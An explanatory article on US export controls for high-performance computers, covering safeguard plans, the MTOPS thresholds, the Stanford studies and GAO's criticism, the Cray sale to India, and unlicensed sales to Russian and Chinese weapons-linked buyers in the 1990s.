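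Three other checks relied less on people at the site. An independent consultant, approved by both governments and paid by the buyer, audited the computer's use and the safeguards every quarter. US officials or the exporter's staff could inspect the centre at short notice, at least once a year, and read source code, input and output data, and old logs. The US government could also require the exporter to set up a remote connection to the computer, in addition to or instead of keeping its own staff on site. The exporter could use this connection to watch work in progress, audit completed jobs and collect the profiles and security logs.

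The bureau estimated that the paperwork would take about five minutes for each usage or authorisation log and half an hour for each monthly report, or six hours of reports a year. Those estimates left out the guards, committees and consultant, which would have cost a buyer far more than the paperwork.

### One project from request to audit

Suppose a technical university in a Tier 3 country bought an 8,000-MTOPS computer in 1996, under a licence that imposed every safeguard on the list. The approved uses included weather research and civil engineering. A team of civil engineers wanted to calculate how wind would shake a planned suspension bridge. The work was harmless, but it involved airflow past a solid object, which also interests missile designers.

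Suppose a team of engineers wants to use the supercomputer. The team leader submits a request that names the users and describes the purpose. A peer review group, with an expert from each department or field that the licence covers, decides what resources the project should need, such as 40 hours of processor time a month. The group sends its recommendation to the security staff and to a technical committee that includes at least one employee of the exporter. The committee approves the accounts and adds the engineers to its list of users, but it rejects one member of the team, a doctoral student from Syria. His colleagues may not run his calculations for him.

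Security staff then open the accounts while an exporter's representative watches. The engineers write their program in development mode at terminals inside the centre. Their wind measurements come from another institute, so the data must go through a separate processor to be examined before the team can load it. After some weeks the program works on a coarse model of the bridge. The security staff and the exporter's representatives examine the code, agree that it calculates wind loads on structures, and certify it.

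Now the team can run the full model in production mode. The operating system logs who ran it, when, and how much processor time it took, and the security staff read the log that day or the next. In the third month the project uses 70 hours instead of 40. The peer review group describes the long runs in its monthly report to the security staff, who can ask the engineers about them. If the university expects the extra hours to push the machine's total use past the monthly limit in its licence, it has to get Commerce's permission first.

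At the end of the quarter the consultant reviews the records. Later in the year an American inspector arrives at short notice, checks the list of users, and compares the logs and stored files with what the licence allows. The inspection should go smoothly if the engineers have kept to the licence and the records are in order.

Suppose, however, that an aeronautics professor at the same university asks to use the certified program to design the fins of a sounding rocket. The technical committee cannot approve this itself, because rocket design is a new use and only Commerce can add one to the licence. If the professor persuades a friend on the bridge team to run his data under the bridge project's account, the program will still be the certified one and may well have a normal profile. To catch him, someone would have to look at the input data or notice the extra hours.

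### The Cray X-MP at India's weather centre

India bought a supercomputer under safeguards almost a decade before the bureau published its list. The Indian government wanted the machine for forecasting the monsoon, and was deadlocked with Washington over the terms for a year. American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use the computer for its own weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported a tentative agreement in December 1986. The details were secret, but observers widely believed that the United States had dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections, which India had objected to as infringements of its sovereignty.

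India and the United States signed the agreement in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. India had asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors, but Washington would approve only the single-processor X-MP/14, in a $20 million sale. A minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the smaller model met the country's needs and that its processor was identical to those in the larger one. The United States thus limited how much computing power India received as well as how India could use it.

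Sources differ on when the computer arrived. The National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF), which ran it, says that the X-MP/14 was chosen in 1988 and that the centre dedicated it on 25 March 1989. AIDMI, an Indian disaster-management institute, dates both the centre and its Cray to 1988. The centre's account is more precise, and 1988 is probably the year the centre was founded.

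*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram 1996), an article in an Indian magazine, said that the United States had sold the computer "grudgingly", kept it under direct American security until 1994, and barred India from using it for space and nuclear research. This account is somewhat at odds with the concessions that observers reported in 1986, although Americans could have guarded a computer that Indians operated.

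A March 1993 article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), describes Indian press reports from May 1992. According to the Times of India, the centre had refused to let other Indian scientists use the supercomputer for "urgent calculations" for a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The Indian papers complained of American highhandedness, while Cray officials cited the same reports as proof that safeguards worked.

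Cray had an interest in saying so, since it was trying to sell India another machine. Still, the episode is fairly good evidence that the safeguards stopped people who openly asked to use the computer for forbidden work, but much weaker evidence about secret use, which would not have reached the newspapers. A weather centre was also easy to monitor, because nearly all of its work was of one kind and a missile engineer would have stood out.

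The second sale was to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, which did many kinds of research. Officials in Washington argued for two years about how to keep the computer away from weapons work, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting. Cray had already built the $10 million machine, which ended up on its factory floor in Wisconsin, where the company used the components to test replacement parts for other customers' computers. Lisa Kjaer, Cray's director of international trade affairs, told Auerbach that the company's product was not superior enough to overcome India's anger at giving up control over how it used the computer. By then India was building its own supercomputers.

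### Lighter terms for banks and similar firms

Few people worried that an airline's booking computer would design a bomb. In the 1996 rule the Bureau of Export Administration offered a reduced set of conditions for computers that did nothing but certain kinds of commercial work:

- financial services, such as banking and securities exchanges
- insurance
- reservation systems
- point-of-sale systems
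- mailing lists for marketing
- stock control for shops and wholesalers

The bureau did not say which conditions it would drop, and such buyers would only "usually" qualify. It did specify one relaxation for commercial firms, which only had to stop Tier 4 nationals from programming the computer. Most buyers had to keep them away from it altogether. A Cuban traveller could therefore book a seat through an airline's computer in Moscow, but a Cuban employee could not write software for it.

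The lighter terms made sense because a customer entering a booking cannot make the computer do anything else. But a bank's own staff could have run a weapons program on its computer, so officials were relying on the bank to use it only for commercial work.

### The standard plan of the 2000s

By the 2000s Commerce was using a much shorter safeguard plan for most sales. Its export agency, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the plan on a web page for exporters, *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. In its guidance on processing licences, BIS estimated that about 90% of licences for Tier 3 countries carried this standard plan. Other agencies could still ask for more safeguards if the buyer or the computer seemed risky.

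The buyer promised to use the computer only for activities that Commerce had approved. The plan also listed work that was forbidden:

- national security work that the exporting country's government had not authorised
- nuclear explosive devices and their specially designed parts
- rockets and unmanned aircraft capable of delivering weapons of mass destruction, along with their specially designed parts
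- nuclear fuel facilities and heavy water plants in countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty
- plants for producing chemical or biological weapons

Some of these categories were broad. The ban on rockets covered space launchers and sounding rockets, so a civilian space agency could not use the machine to design its launch vehicle. The ban on unmanned aircraft covered target and reconnaissance drones. The clause on nuclear fuel mattered for India, Pakistan and Israel, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

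The plan also defined "computational access" as "the ability to create, load, or execute a program". This included the powers of a system administrator, but not retrieving stored data or entering transactions into an approved program, as a bank clerk does. The definition let officials classify users by what they could make the computer do, regardless of where they were. For example, a physicist who submitted her own program from another city had computational access.

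Buyers could not allow remote computational access unless Commerce authorised it, and those with permission had to keep an audit trail of all users. The application had to state where any remote users were and whether their access would be full or limited. If remote users could run software of their own choosing, Commerce might require an addendum to the plan for each remote site, usually signed by someone responsible for that site. A large company whose branches ran only business or financial software needed a single plan, signed by the system administrator or an official of the parent company.

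| Subject | 1996 list | Standard plan |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Certification before any production run | Inspection as necessary |
| Usage logs | Daily inspection; kept at least one year | Inspection as necessary; kept at least two years |
| Processor time | Monthly limit in the licence | No monthly limit |
| Exporter's staff | On site or on call | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every quarter | Not required |
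| American inspection | At short notice, at least once a year | At short notice, no set frequency |
| Upgrades | No separate condition | Only with Commerce's approval |

This comparison sets the full 1996 list against the standard plan, so it exaggerates the change for buyers who had faced only part of the list, but the approach did change. Under the full list, the exporter's staff and the security staff had to approve a program before it could run at scale. Under the standard plan, the buyer's security staff supervised the computer alone, and outsiders learned what it had been used for only if they came to inspect. The frequency of inspections and what inspectors could learn therefore mattered much more. The longer retention period for logs suited this arrangement, since an inspector might arrive long after the work was done.

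The new clause on upgrades reflected a change in how computers were built. The owner of an old Cray could hardly have enlarged it without Cray's help, but a buyer whose machine was built from standard processors might add more of them, or join two machines together, and end up with a computer that Commerce would not have licensed.

### When the buyer's government had to sign

Under the 1996 rule, the export control authority of the buyer's country had to certify the plan, using wording supplied by the Bureau of Export Administration. The foreign agency stated that the buyer had declared it would use the computer only for the stated purposes and follow the safeguards. The agency also promised to tell the United States about any evidence, such as a change of ownership, that might affect the safeguards. It did not promise to look for such evidence, although American officials could ask for further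 assurances in particular cases.

The certificate made misuse a diplomatic matter as well as a breach of a company's written commitments. A government that had signed it would find it harder to claim ignorance if a military laboratory took over the computer. The signature gave the least protection when the government itself was likely to misuse the computer, which was also when protection was most needed.

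Later, Commerce asked for government certification more selectively and accepted most commercial buyers' own certification. The Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to expect to need a government signature when a Tier 3 buyer was a military body or a university, or when the computer was particularly fast. It also examined applications from universities and research institutes more closely than most, especially if remote users could run their own programs.

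The bureau required the buyer to sign the plan and deliver it to the appropriate agency of its own government. That agency certified the plan and gave it to an official at the US embassy, who forwarded it to the licensing officer in Washington. The exporter, which stood to profit from the sale, could identify the right agency and explain the process to it but could not handle the signed plan.

Chinese buyers also needed an end-user certificate from the trade ministry in Beijing. The ministry issued these only to companies that were legal entities under Chinese law, so exporters to other companies submitted an American form instead.

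### The requirement today

In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* removed the 36 conditions from Commerce's regulations because exporters could find a sample plan on Commerce's website. The rule kept the requirement for a plan but moved it to the instructions for licence applications. Exporters could no longer wait for Commerce to ask for a plan and had to enclose a signed one with the application.

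Anyone applying for a licence to send a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country must still include a safeguard plan signed by the end user, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* as it stood in August 2026. The same applies to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, to transfers within any of these countries, and to parts for upgrading a computer already there. Libya and Sudan were also listed in 2006 but no longer are.

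The regulation refers the exporter to the sample plan on Commerce's website instead of listing the conditions, so officials can revise the standard terms without amending the rule. The performance limit is now so high that few sales can come under the rule. The paragraphs that follow the rule deal with licence applications for AI chips.

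## The case for raising the thresholds

The case for raising the thresholds was mainly about enforcement. The Clinton administration and the computer makers argued that fast computers had become ordinary goods and that the government could no longer keep them from a determined buyer. Requiring a licence anyway delayed American companies and perhaps lost them the sale, while the buyer found an equivalent machine elsewhere. Most of the analysis behind this position came from a 1995 Stanford study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart.

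Companies had been complaining about the export limits for years. According to Goodman and colleagues, when Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics early in 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limits because her company was now building workstations that exceeded them. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* argues that controls fall hardest on the newest products, where American firms have their greatest advantage, and so weaken the commercial technology on which national security also depends. It cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that export controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. That estimate covers all controlled goods, and the share due to computers is unknown.

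### From three premises to a threshold

Goodman and colleagues turned their three conditions for the controls into a test of the policy. If some vital problems need fast computers, countries of concern can work on those problems, and governments can control the machines, then there should be a range of MTOPS ratings within which a threshold makes sense. If there is no such range, the policy is no longer justified.

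The lower bound for the threshold is the rating of the fastest computer that a restricted country can get regardless of the controls. That computer is either the fastest one the country already has or can build, or the fastest Western one that nobody can keep track of, whichever is faster. A lower threshold would commit the government to controlling computers it cannot control.

To set the upper bound, the researchers looked for the least demanding military application that mattered to national security and needed more computing power than the lower bound. A threshold above that application's requirement would remove export controls from the computers needed to run it.

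Goodman and colleagues drew on Defense Department data covering about 700 applications and interviewed some of the people who ran them. They asked for the least powerful computer that could do each job, then looked up its rating. Engineers were not used to this question, because they always want a faster machine and soon fill it with bigger problems. But the machine an engineer uses is a poor guide to what a foreign engineer would need. Goodman and colleagues cited the design of the F-22 fighter as work that did not require a supercomputer. They also expected the minimum for a given problem to fall over time as programmers found better methods.

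The study took only about three months, so its interviews covered just a small fraction of the applications. It left the second condition, whether particular countries could make use of the computers, largely to the intelligence agencies.

The analysis of the lower bound began with what Russia, China and India could build. All three had tried to make up for slow processors by combining many of them, and by the 1990s they were increasingly using Western chips. American workstation makers had adopted the same approach with newer chips, and their products had overtaken nearly everything the three countries built. The lower bound therefore depended on which American machines the government could no longer control.

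### Why control was supposed to last two years

Goodman and colleagues defined a controllable computer as one that officials and manufacturers could track and monitor at a tolerable cost. They admitted that "tolerable" was partly a matter of opinion. Six things made the job harder:

- **Size.** A machine that fits beside a desk is easier to move than one that needs liquid cooling and a special power supply.
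- **Age.** Owners replace old machines and sell them on, often without telling the manufacturer.
- **Room for upgrades.** A buyer can start with a small, unrestricted machine and add processors.
- **Numbers.** A company can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of where tracking became difficult ran from about 200 machines to several thousand.
- **Sales channels.** When dealers and other resellers handle a machine, no single company follows it from factory to user.
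- **Entry price.** Below about half a million dollars, many university and corporate departments can buy a machine from their own budgets.

The Silicon Graphics Challenge series had most of these features. The company had sold several thousand of the cabinets, many through third parties. In March 1994 one model, the PowerChallenge, cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the full 18. Buyers could add processors without the company's help. Silicon Graphics was confident it still knew where nearly all its cabinets were, but it could not know how many processors each one contained.

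The researchers estimated that a machine like this became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped. By then the manufacturer was bringing out a successor, many of the machines were in use, and a second-hand market had developed. The two-year lag made their forecasts for the next two years less speculative than they might seem, since the machines that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995.

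Two years may even have been an overestimate of how long the controls could work. Workstation makers commonly made 70 to 90% of a model's lifetime sales in that period, and Goodman and colleagues thought control of some models might fail after one year. However, they inferred these estimates from how the industry sold its products and had not counted the machines that were diverted.

### The 1995 figures

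Applying the two-year rule to the fastest workstation-type machines gave a lower bound of about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. In their summary, the researchers rounded these to 4,000–5,000 for mid-1995 and 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. They expected the bound to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

There was still something left to control. About half of the 500 most powerful computers installed around the world in June 1995 were above the lower bound. So were two groups of military applications, one starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and the other at about 10,000. Goodman and colleagues set out four options:

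| Threshold in MTOPS | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 4,200–5,000 | Controls whatever can be controlled, but goes out of date in 1996 and 1997 |
| 5,000–7,000 | Gives up very few more applications and lasts through 1996 |
| 7,000–10,000 | Gives up work on underwater sound sensors, radar imaging and ships' infrared search systems |
| 10,000–15,000 | Also gives up military weather forecasting, unmanned aircraft and some simulation of nuclear blasts |

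The figures supported a threshold just under 7,000. Raising it from 4,000 to that level would do little harm to security, because few important applications fell between the two. Manufacturers would gain little at first, since they had sold only several tens of machines in that range worldwide, for millions of dollars each. They would gain more within one to three years, when such machines were expected to cost less than a million dollars and sell in much greater numbers.

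The administration's 1996 limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 was 7,000 MTOPS, at the top of the second option. That choice followed from the analysis, but the analysis implied that it would not last. The researchers forecast that the lower bound would reach the first group of applications in 1997 and pass the start of the second before 2000. They expected new applications to appear at higher performance levels, but thought that most national security computing was already possible on uncontrollable machines or would be by the end of the decade. They wanted the government to repeat the analysis every year instead of waiting for industry pressure to build up, as it had in the past.

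They considered it all but inevitable that an adversary would one day use an American computer to design or operate a system that harmed Americans, but they argued that hardware controls could do little to prevent it. They suggested that the United States seek its advantage in other ways, such as giving its own military users early access to new machines and preserving their long experience in using them.

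### The 1998 follow-up

In May 1998, Commerce and Defense released a second Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. They found plenty of military applications, but it was getting harder to find any that were extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively, and that would suffer severely without a computer the government could still control.

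When it announced the study, the Bureau of Export Administration also declared the 1995 forecast a success because, as predicted, computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available by 1997. This was an easy test, since the 1995 study had already put the lower bound at twice that level and had expected it to reach 7,500 MTOPS by 1997.

A year later, the White House (1999) fact sheet *Export Controls on Computers* announced that computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less had become uncontrollable because they were so widely sold. The White House expected single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS to be on sale by early 2000. Its 6,500 MTOPS figure was lower than Goodman and colleagues had forecast for 1997 and well under half of what they had forecast for the end of the decade. Either the bound had risen more slowly than they expected or officials were applying a stricter standard.

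Georgia Tech, in its listing of the 1998 study, describes it as much of the basis for the 1999 changes. To deal with upgrades, the study also proposed that officials review each computer at its highest attainable performance instead of its performance as shipped, according to GAO. For example, a machine with four of the 350-megahertz Pentium II chips used earlier, sharing memory, rates 1,327 MTOPS, below the 2,000 limit for military buyers in Tier 3. If its cabinet can hold 16 chips, the full machine rates 5,002. Under the proposal, officials would review the sale as that of a 5,002-MTOPS computer, so it would no longer matter whether the buyer added chips in secret.

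This would have closed a gap, but at any given threshold it would also have brought many small machines under control because of processors their owners might never buy. Manufacturers would have gained from it only if the threshold had also risen.

The 1999 White House decision also weakened the upper bound. The national security agencies had determined that no definitive line separated levels of computing power by their military usefulness. If so, officials had no particular application to set a threshold beneath and could use only the lower bound. They set the new limit for military buyers in Tier 3 at that bound, 6,500 MTOPS, the level they had called uncontrollable. For civilian buyers they chose 12,300 MTOPS, nearly double that level, partly because they wanted the policy to remain effective for at least six months. Eventually, the White House hoped to stop making ad hoc judgments about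 levels and tie the controls to whatever computers and chips were selling in the hundreds of thousands or millions.

### GAO's criticism and the replies

In September 1998 GAO published a review of how the administration had reached its 1996 decision. GAO accepted that technology was making control harder, but objected that the Stanford researchers had no empirical evidence for their claim that the government had already lost control of machines of a given speed. They presumed that some computers leaked to countries of concern and that stopping the leaks would cost too much, but estimated neither the leakage nor the cost. Their criteria were also vague. A company might lose track of its machines at 200 units or at several thousand, and the choice greatly affected which models counted as uncontrollable.

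GAO also found that the study discussed only American uses of the computers, although Commerce and Defense had asked for an assessment of how countries of concern could use them for military purposes. The principal author told GAO that the US government did not systematically collect the data needed for that assessment. The study had recommended gathering the data, but the administration raised the thresholds without doing so. In a companion report, GAO noted that, except for nuclear weapons, officials had still not identified how particular countries might use the computers or at what performance levels.

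If computers below 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, the limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in Tier 3 was at most half the level that officials could enforce. The officials responsible could neither explain the limit nor produce any documents showing how they had chosen it. One possible defence is that a low limit lets the government review a sale even if it cannot stop the buyer from getting a similar machine elsewhere. Goodman and colleagues had mentioned this use. The same argument would also have supported keeping the civilian limit low.

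Commerce replied that the old policy was "a relic of the Cold War" and that GAO was using an outdated test, foreign availability. Under the export control statute, a product has foreign availability if restricted countries can get it without restriction from sources outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. GAO had found that computers above 2,000 MTOPS did not meet this test. American companies' subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, and Japan and Germany had controls similar to the American ones. Commerce considered these findings irrelevant in a global market. GAO pointed out that Commerce had told Congress only that March that the key to effective controls was to set them above foreign availability.

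The two sides were partly addressing different questions. The Stanford researchers argued that American machines would reach restricted countries through dealers and second-hand sales, which could happen even if no foreign company made anything comparable. GAO's survey of foreign manufacturers could not refute that. But the claim still needed evidence, and neither the researchers nor the administration provided a measurement of how many machines were reaching those countries this way.

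Commerce also argued that computing power was secondary for many military applications, and that computers were not a "choke point" in military production. GAO asked for the research behind these claims, and Commerce provided none beyond the Stanford study. GAO added that the Defense Department's own list of militarily critical technologies included high-performance computing.

Defense said that the Stanford study was only one of many inputs and that the department had taken the security risks into account. At a Senate hearing on the day GAO released its report, Senator Carl Levin read Defense's statements to Harold Johnson of GAO and asked whether he disagreed with each one (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). Johnson answered that someone could "consider" a question for 30 seconds and move on, and that GAO had seen no study. His colleague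 Jeffrey Phillips described some of the other inputs. He said the intelligence agencies had mostly ranked countries by their general proliferation activity, without looking at what they would do with fast computers. The Institute for Defense Analyses had contributed a very technical feasibility study, which he said did not seem to have played a major part in the decision.

Johnson acknowledged that GAO's criticism had limits. His team had not worked out where the thresholds should be, and it lacked the capability to judge whether the 1996 change had harmed national security. GAO had shown that the administration had not proved its case for the change, but the change could still have been justified.

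### The rise to 190,000 MTOPS

Under the 1998 law, the President's report to Congress on each increase had to cover whether computers between the old and new levels were available from foreign countries, all the military uses such computers could have, and how those uses would affect American security. In August 2002, GAO found the George W. Bush administration's report on the rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS inadequate on all three.

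Officials had told Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium chips, capable of nearly 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the officials had named. As of May 2002, only Unisys was producing such a server. Some of the others planned to do so in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. According to a market research firm, no company had shipped one in the first quarter of 2002.

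Industry representatives had supplied the forecast, telling Defense officials that such servers were about to flood the market and that China was the long-term market that mattered. Officials had opened their review after a letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, co-chaired by Unisys's director of government affairs. Goodman and colleagues had suggested in 1995 that those who wanted looser controls should bear some of the burden of proof. Industry did supply the evidence in this case, but nobody in government checked it properly. Commerce did no formal study of foreign availability, and senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for one.

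Little trade was at stake yet. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for sales to China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year.

Defense officials acknowledged that the administration had based the new level on the market and on what it believed it could control, not on military applications. By then, computers of 190,000 MTOPS or less could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. GAO saw this as a reason to study what other countries would do with such machines before releasing them. The State Department disagreed. It conceded that the justification had gaps, but argued that the vast majority of weapons work could run on uncontrolled computers anyway, if a little more slowly, and that buyers could link small machines into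 clusters.

Commerce made the same point by quoting GAO, which had said in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective because they could not stop countries from linking lower-performance machines into clusters. GAO replied that clusters were slower and harder to operate than a single large computer, and that a higher threshold would let buyers avoid those drawbacks.

The increase came too early by the standard of the 1995 study. Under the two-year rule, a server that reached the market in 2002 would have remained controllable until about 2004. The decision was easier to defend if clusters counted towards the lower bound, but Goodman and colleagues had excluded clusters because they performed well on only some kinds of problem.

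### Proposals to abandon MTOPS

Both sides complained about MTOPS as a unit. Goodman and colleagues thought that computers and their uses had become too varied to be measured by a single number. In one NASA test, slightly over half of the programs were too big to run on any of the facility's workstations, regardless of processor speed. An aircraft computer also has to be small, withstand vibration and deliver each answer on time, none of which affects its MTOPS rating.

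They proposed that the government list the military applications it most wanted to deny to others, then remove any that a foreign country could carry out at a similar cost, counting the extra time and labour, on computers whose export could not be controlled. Officials would then build a profile of what the remaining applications needed, including memory, speed of links between processors, size and reliability as well as raw speed. A computer that matched a profile would need closer review. A very fast machine with too little memory might therefore be exported freely, even though a slower one rugged enough for a warship might need review.

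The proposal depended on an inventory of all national security computing, but in 2002 Defense officials told GAO that they kept no such inventory, questioned its value and thought it might be impossible to construct.

GAO called for new performance measures in December 2000 and repeated in 2002 that MTOPS was outdated. Commerce answered that the 1998 law required the government to use it. A bill then before Congress would have repealed that requirement. Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted to go further and remove computer hardware from the common control list. At their December 2001 meeting, the European Union proposed dropping the MTOPS limit. The American delegation refused, partly because of the law, and asked the other members to raise the limit to 190,000 instead.

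The State Department doubted that a better measure than MTOPS existed. It told GAO in 2002 that officials and companies had been looking for one for more than 15 years. It said that "adjusted Gflops", a measure based on billions of floating-point operations per second, had the same problems as MTOPS, that it would favour some manufacturers' designs over others, and that the Wassenaar countries would not accept it. In 2005 those countries accepted a similar measure, the weighted teraflop.

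## The case for keeping the thresholds low

Supporters of low thresholds argued that export controls could slow a weapons programme and raise its costs, even if they could not keep fast computers out of every weapons laboratory, and that this was worth some lost sales. They also objected that, under the 1996 thresholds, the seller now decided whether the buyer was a civilian in many sales to countries such as China and Russia.

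Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, made this case in articles and before Congress. The House select committee on China, known as the Cox committee after its chairman, Christopher Cox, reached similar conclusions in 1999. Senators Thad Cochran and Fred Thompson held hearings on the subject. The armed services committees of both houses asked GAO to review the controls, and Congress tightened the controls through the committees' annual defence bill.

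### Delay without denial

Milhollin's model was CoCom. At a May 2000 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000), he said that the Soviet Union could always obtain a Western product if it wanted one badly enough, but that the product often came without manuals, training or spare parts and was junk six months later because nobody could service it. The argument fits the Cray machines of the 1980s, whose owners needed the manufacturer's help for years, better than it fits a server built from standard chips.

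Clinton's own officials accepted that export controls could slow proliferation. Mitchel Wallerstein, the Pentagon official responsible for countering proliferation, testified in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls* (1997) that well-enforced controls "can and do dramatically slow the pace of proliferation" and make it more expensive. He still defended the 1996 thresholds because he thought lower-powered computers had become commodities. The two sides disagreed more about whether a low threshold would delay proliferation than about the value of delay.

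Milhollin thought an American refusal was useful even when the buyer went elsewhere. He described a Chinese company that had tried to buy an advanced American machine tool for a plant he expected to make missiles and military aircraft. Newspapers exposed the deal, Washington did not approve it, and a European company filled the order. Milhollin called this a victory. If the Americans had made the sale, he said, they could hardly have asked a European company to turn away Iran the next time. He also recalled that during the Gulf War Israelis had found German markings on fragments of the Scud missiles that hit Tel Aviv, and he did not want anyone to find American ones.

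For similar reasons, Milhollin opposed a Senate bill that would have freed a product from control if manufacturers sold it in large quantities or restricted countries could buy it abroad. He applied the bill's tests to other controlled goods, including switches that can fire a nuclear weapon and valves for uranium enrichment plants, and concluded that it would free them all. Even North Korean rocket motors would pass, since several countries were already buying them. Dan Hoydysh, who spoke for the computer makers at the same hearing, answered that the President could override a release. Milhollin's examples are a good argument against using availability as the only test for weapons parts, but they are weaker evidence about business computers, which banks and airlines were also buying.

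The Cox committee worried about how many machines China was getting as well as how fast they were. By its count, American companies exported 23 computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to China without a licence in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and planned to ship another 434 in the first nine months of 1998. Adding 23 licensed machines, it put the possible total at 603. The committee believed that China was already using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but it had little direct evidence of what China did with the American machines. Chinese organisations working on missiles, submarines and aircraft had obtained some of them, and without reliable inspections nobody could rule out diversion.

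The committee's total was probably too high. The 434 were sales that companies had told Commerce they planned to make, and GAO later reported only 191 actual exports to China in the year to 17 November 1998. Even 191 was a large increase on 1996.

Export thresholds also did not restrict computers that stayed in the United States. William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told Senator Richard Durbin at the 1997 hearing that if he were the Chinese, he would set up an American front company, buy a computer there and send the results home. The Cox committee found a similar gap at the American nuclear weapons laboratories, where visiting foreigners used powerful computers. The rules could treat such access as an export, but Commerce officials could not recall any licence applications from the laboratories.

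### Who decided that a buyer was a civilian

Before 1996 an American company needed an individual licence to export a high-performance computer anywhere except Japan. To prove a violation, investigators only had to show that a computer had been exported without the required licence. Under the new rules, exporters screened their own customers, and Commerce had to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was military or was working on weapons. The regulations defined knowledge broadly enough to cover a company that deliberately ignored warning signs, but Commerce had no case against a company that a buyer had genuinely deceived.

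Cochran complained at the 1997 hearing that the government had put exporters on "the honor system". Reinsch replied that Commerce had told the few companies involved what warning signs to look for and had invited them to ask about particular buyers. He said the companies by and large had little difficulty telling which buyers were military. But he acknowledged that Commerce had so far publicly named only two suspect organisations, one in Israel and one in India. A longer list was due within about a week. Officials sometimes withheld a name because publishing it could reveal how the intelligence agencies had learned about the organisation.

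Military buyers were especially hard to tell from civilian ones in China. William Schneider, a former State Department official, told the same hearing that the Chinese army owned more than 20,000 businesses and that many were fronts for defence deals. Reinsch agreed that the distinction was hard to make there. Silicon Graphics had sold a supercomputer to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A salesman could truthfully have described the academy as a research body, but according to Cochran it had also worked on a missile that could reach the United States and on uranium enrichment for nuclear weapons. Reinsch said that the government was looking into the sale.

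As a partial remedy, Milhollin used public sources to list 50 Chinese companies that he considered dangerous buyers, and he recommended that the Senate committee send the list to the State Department for review. Sellers would have to apply for a licence to fill an order from any company on the final list, but the application would not necessarily be refused. Milhollin said that Hoydysh had agreed, in an interview, that industry would welcome more guidance. Such a list would have helped sellers without lowering any threshold, although a buyer could have evaded it by ordering through an unlisted company.

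### The unlicensed sales to Russia and China

In January 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought five American supercomputers, four from Silicon Graphics and one from IBM. They were for Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16, two laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Cochran said Mikhailov had made clear that Russia would use the computers to design new nuclear weapons. Thompson dated the exports to 1996 and GAO to 1997. Mikhailov's January announcement makes 1996 the more likely year for the purchases, though some deliveries may have come later.

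According to Thompson, both companies claimed that they had not known the sites were weapons laboratories. IBM had particular reason to know, because in the autumn of 1996 Commerce had declined to approve applications from IBM and Hewlett-Packard to send similar computers to the same ministry. On 31 July 1998 the Justice Department announced that IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. had pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating export laws by selling computers to Arzamas-16. The company received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 a count. The government was still investigating the sale to Chelyabinsk-70 late that year.

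In the Chinese case, Automated Systems Ltd., a Hong Kong reseller of Sun Microsystems computers, sold one on 26 December 1996 to an institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before delivery, the machine was resold to a "Changsha Science and Technology Institute", which received it in March 1997. Automated Systems later told Sun that it had believed the Changsha institute was a teaching institution under the education ministry.

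A Commerce enforcement official, Frank Deliberti, asked the US embassy in Beijing about the institute and passed what he learned to Sun, which began trying to get the computer back. China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had any military connection. It then told the embassy that the institute did not exist and that the end-use statements were fictitious. The real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, which reportedly belonged to the government's defence technology commission. The ministry also said that Sun had known about Yuanwang's military ties. The computer was back in the United States on 6 November 1997, and Commerce's investigation was still open a year later.

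The companies had sold all these machines without a licence, so no safeguard plan covered them.

If Sun's reseller was telling the truth, a false name and a false purpose were enough to deceive it, and an official with access to intelligence might have detected the deception. IBM, by contrast, had already seen Commerce decline to approve a similar sale to the same ministry, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its sale. The rules already required a licence for sales to weapons laboratories and military buyers, but they did not require anyone outside the company to see the buyer's name before the computer was shipped.

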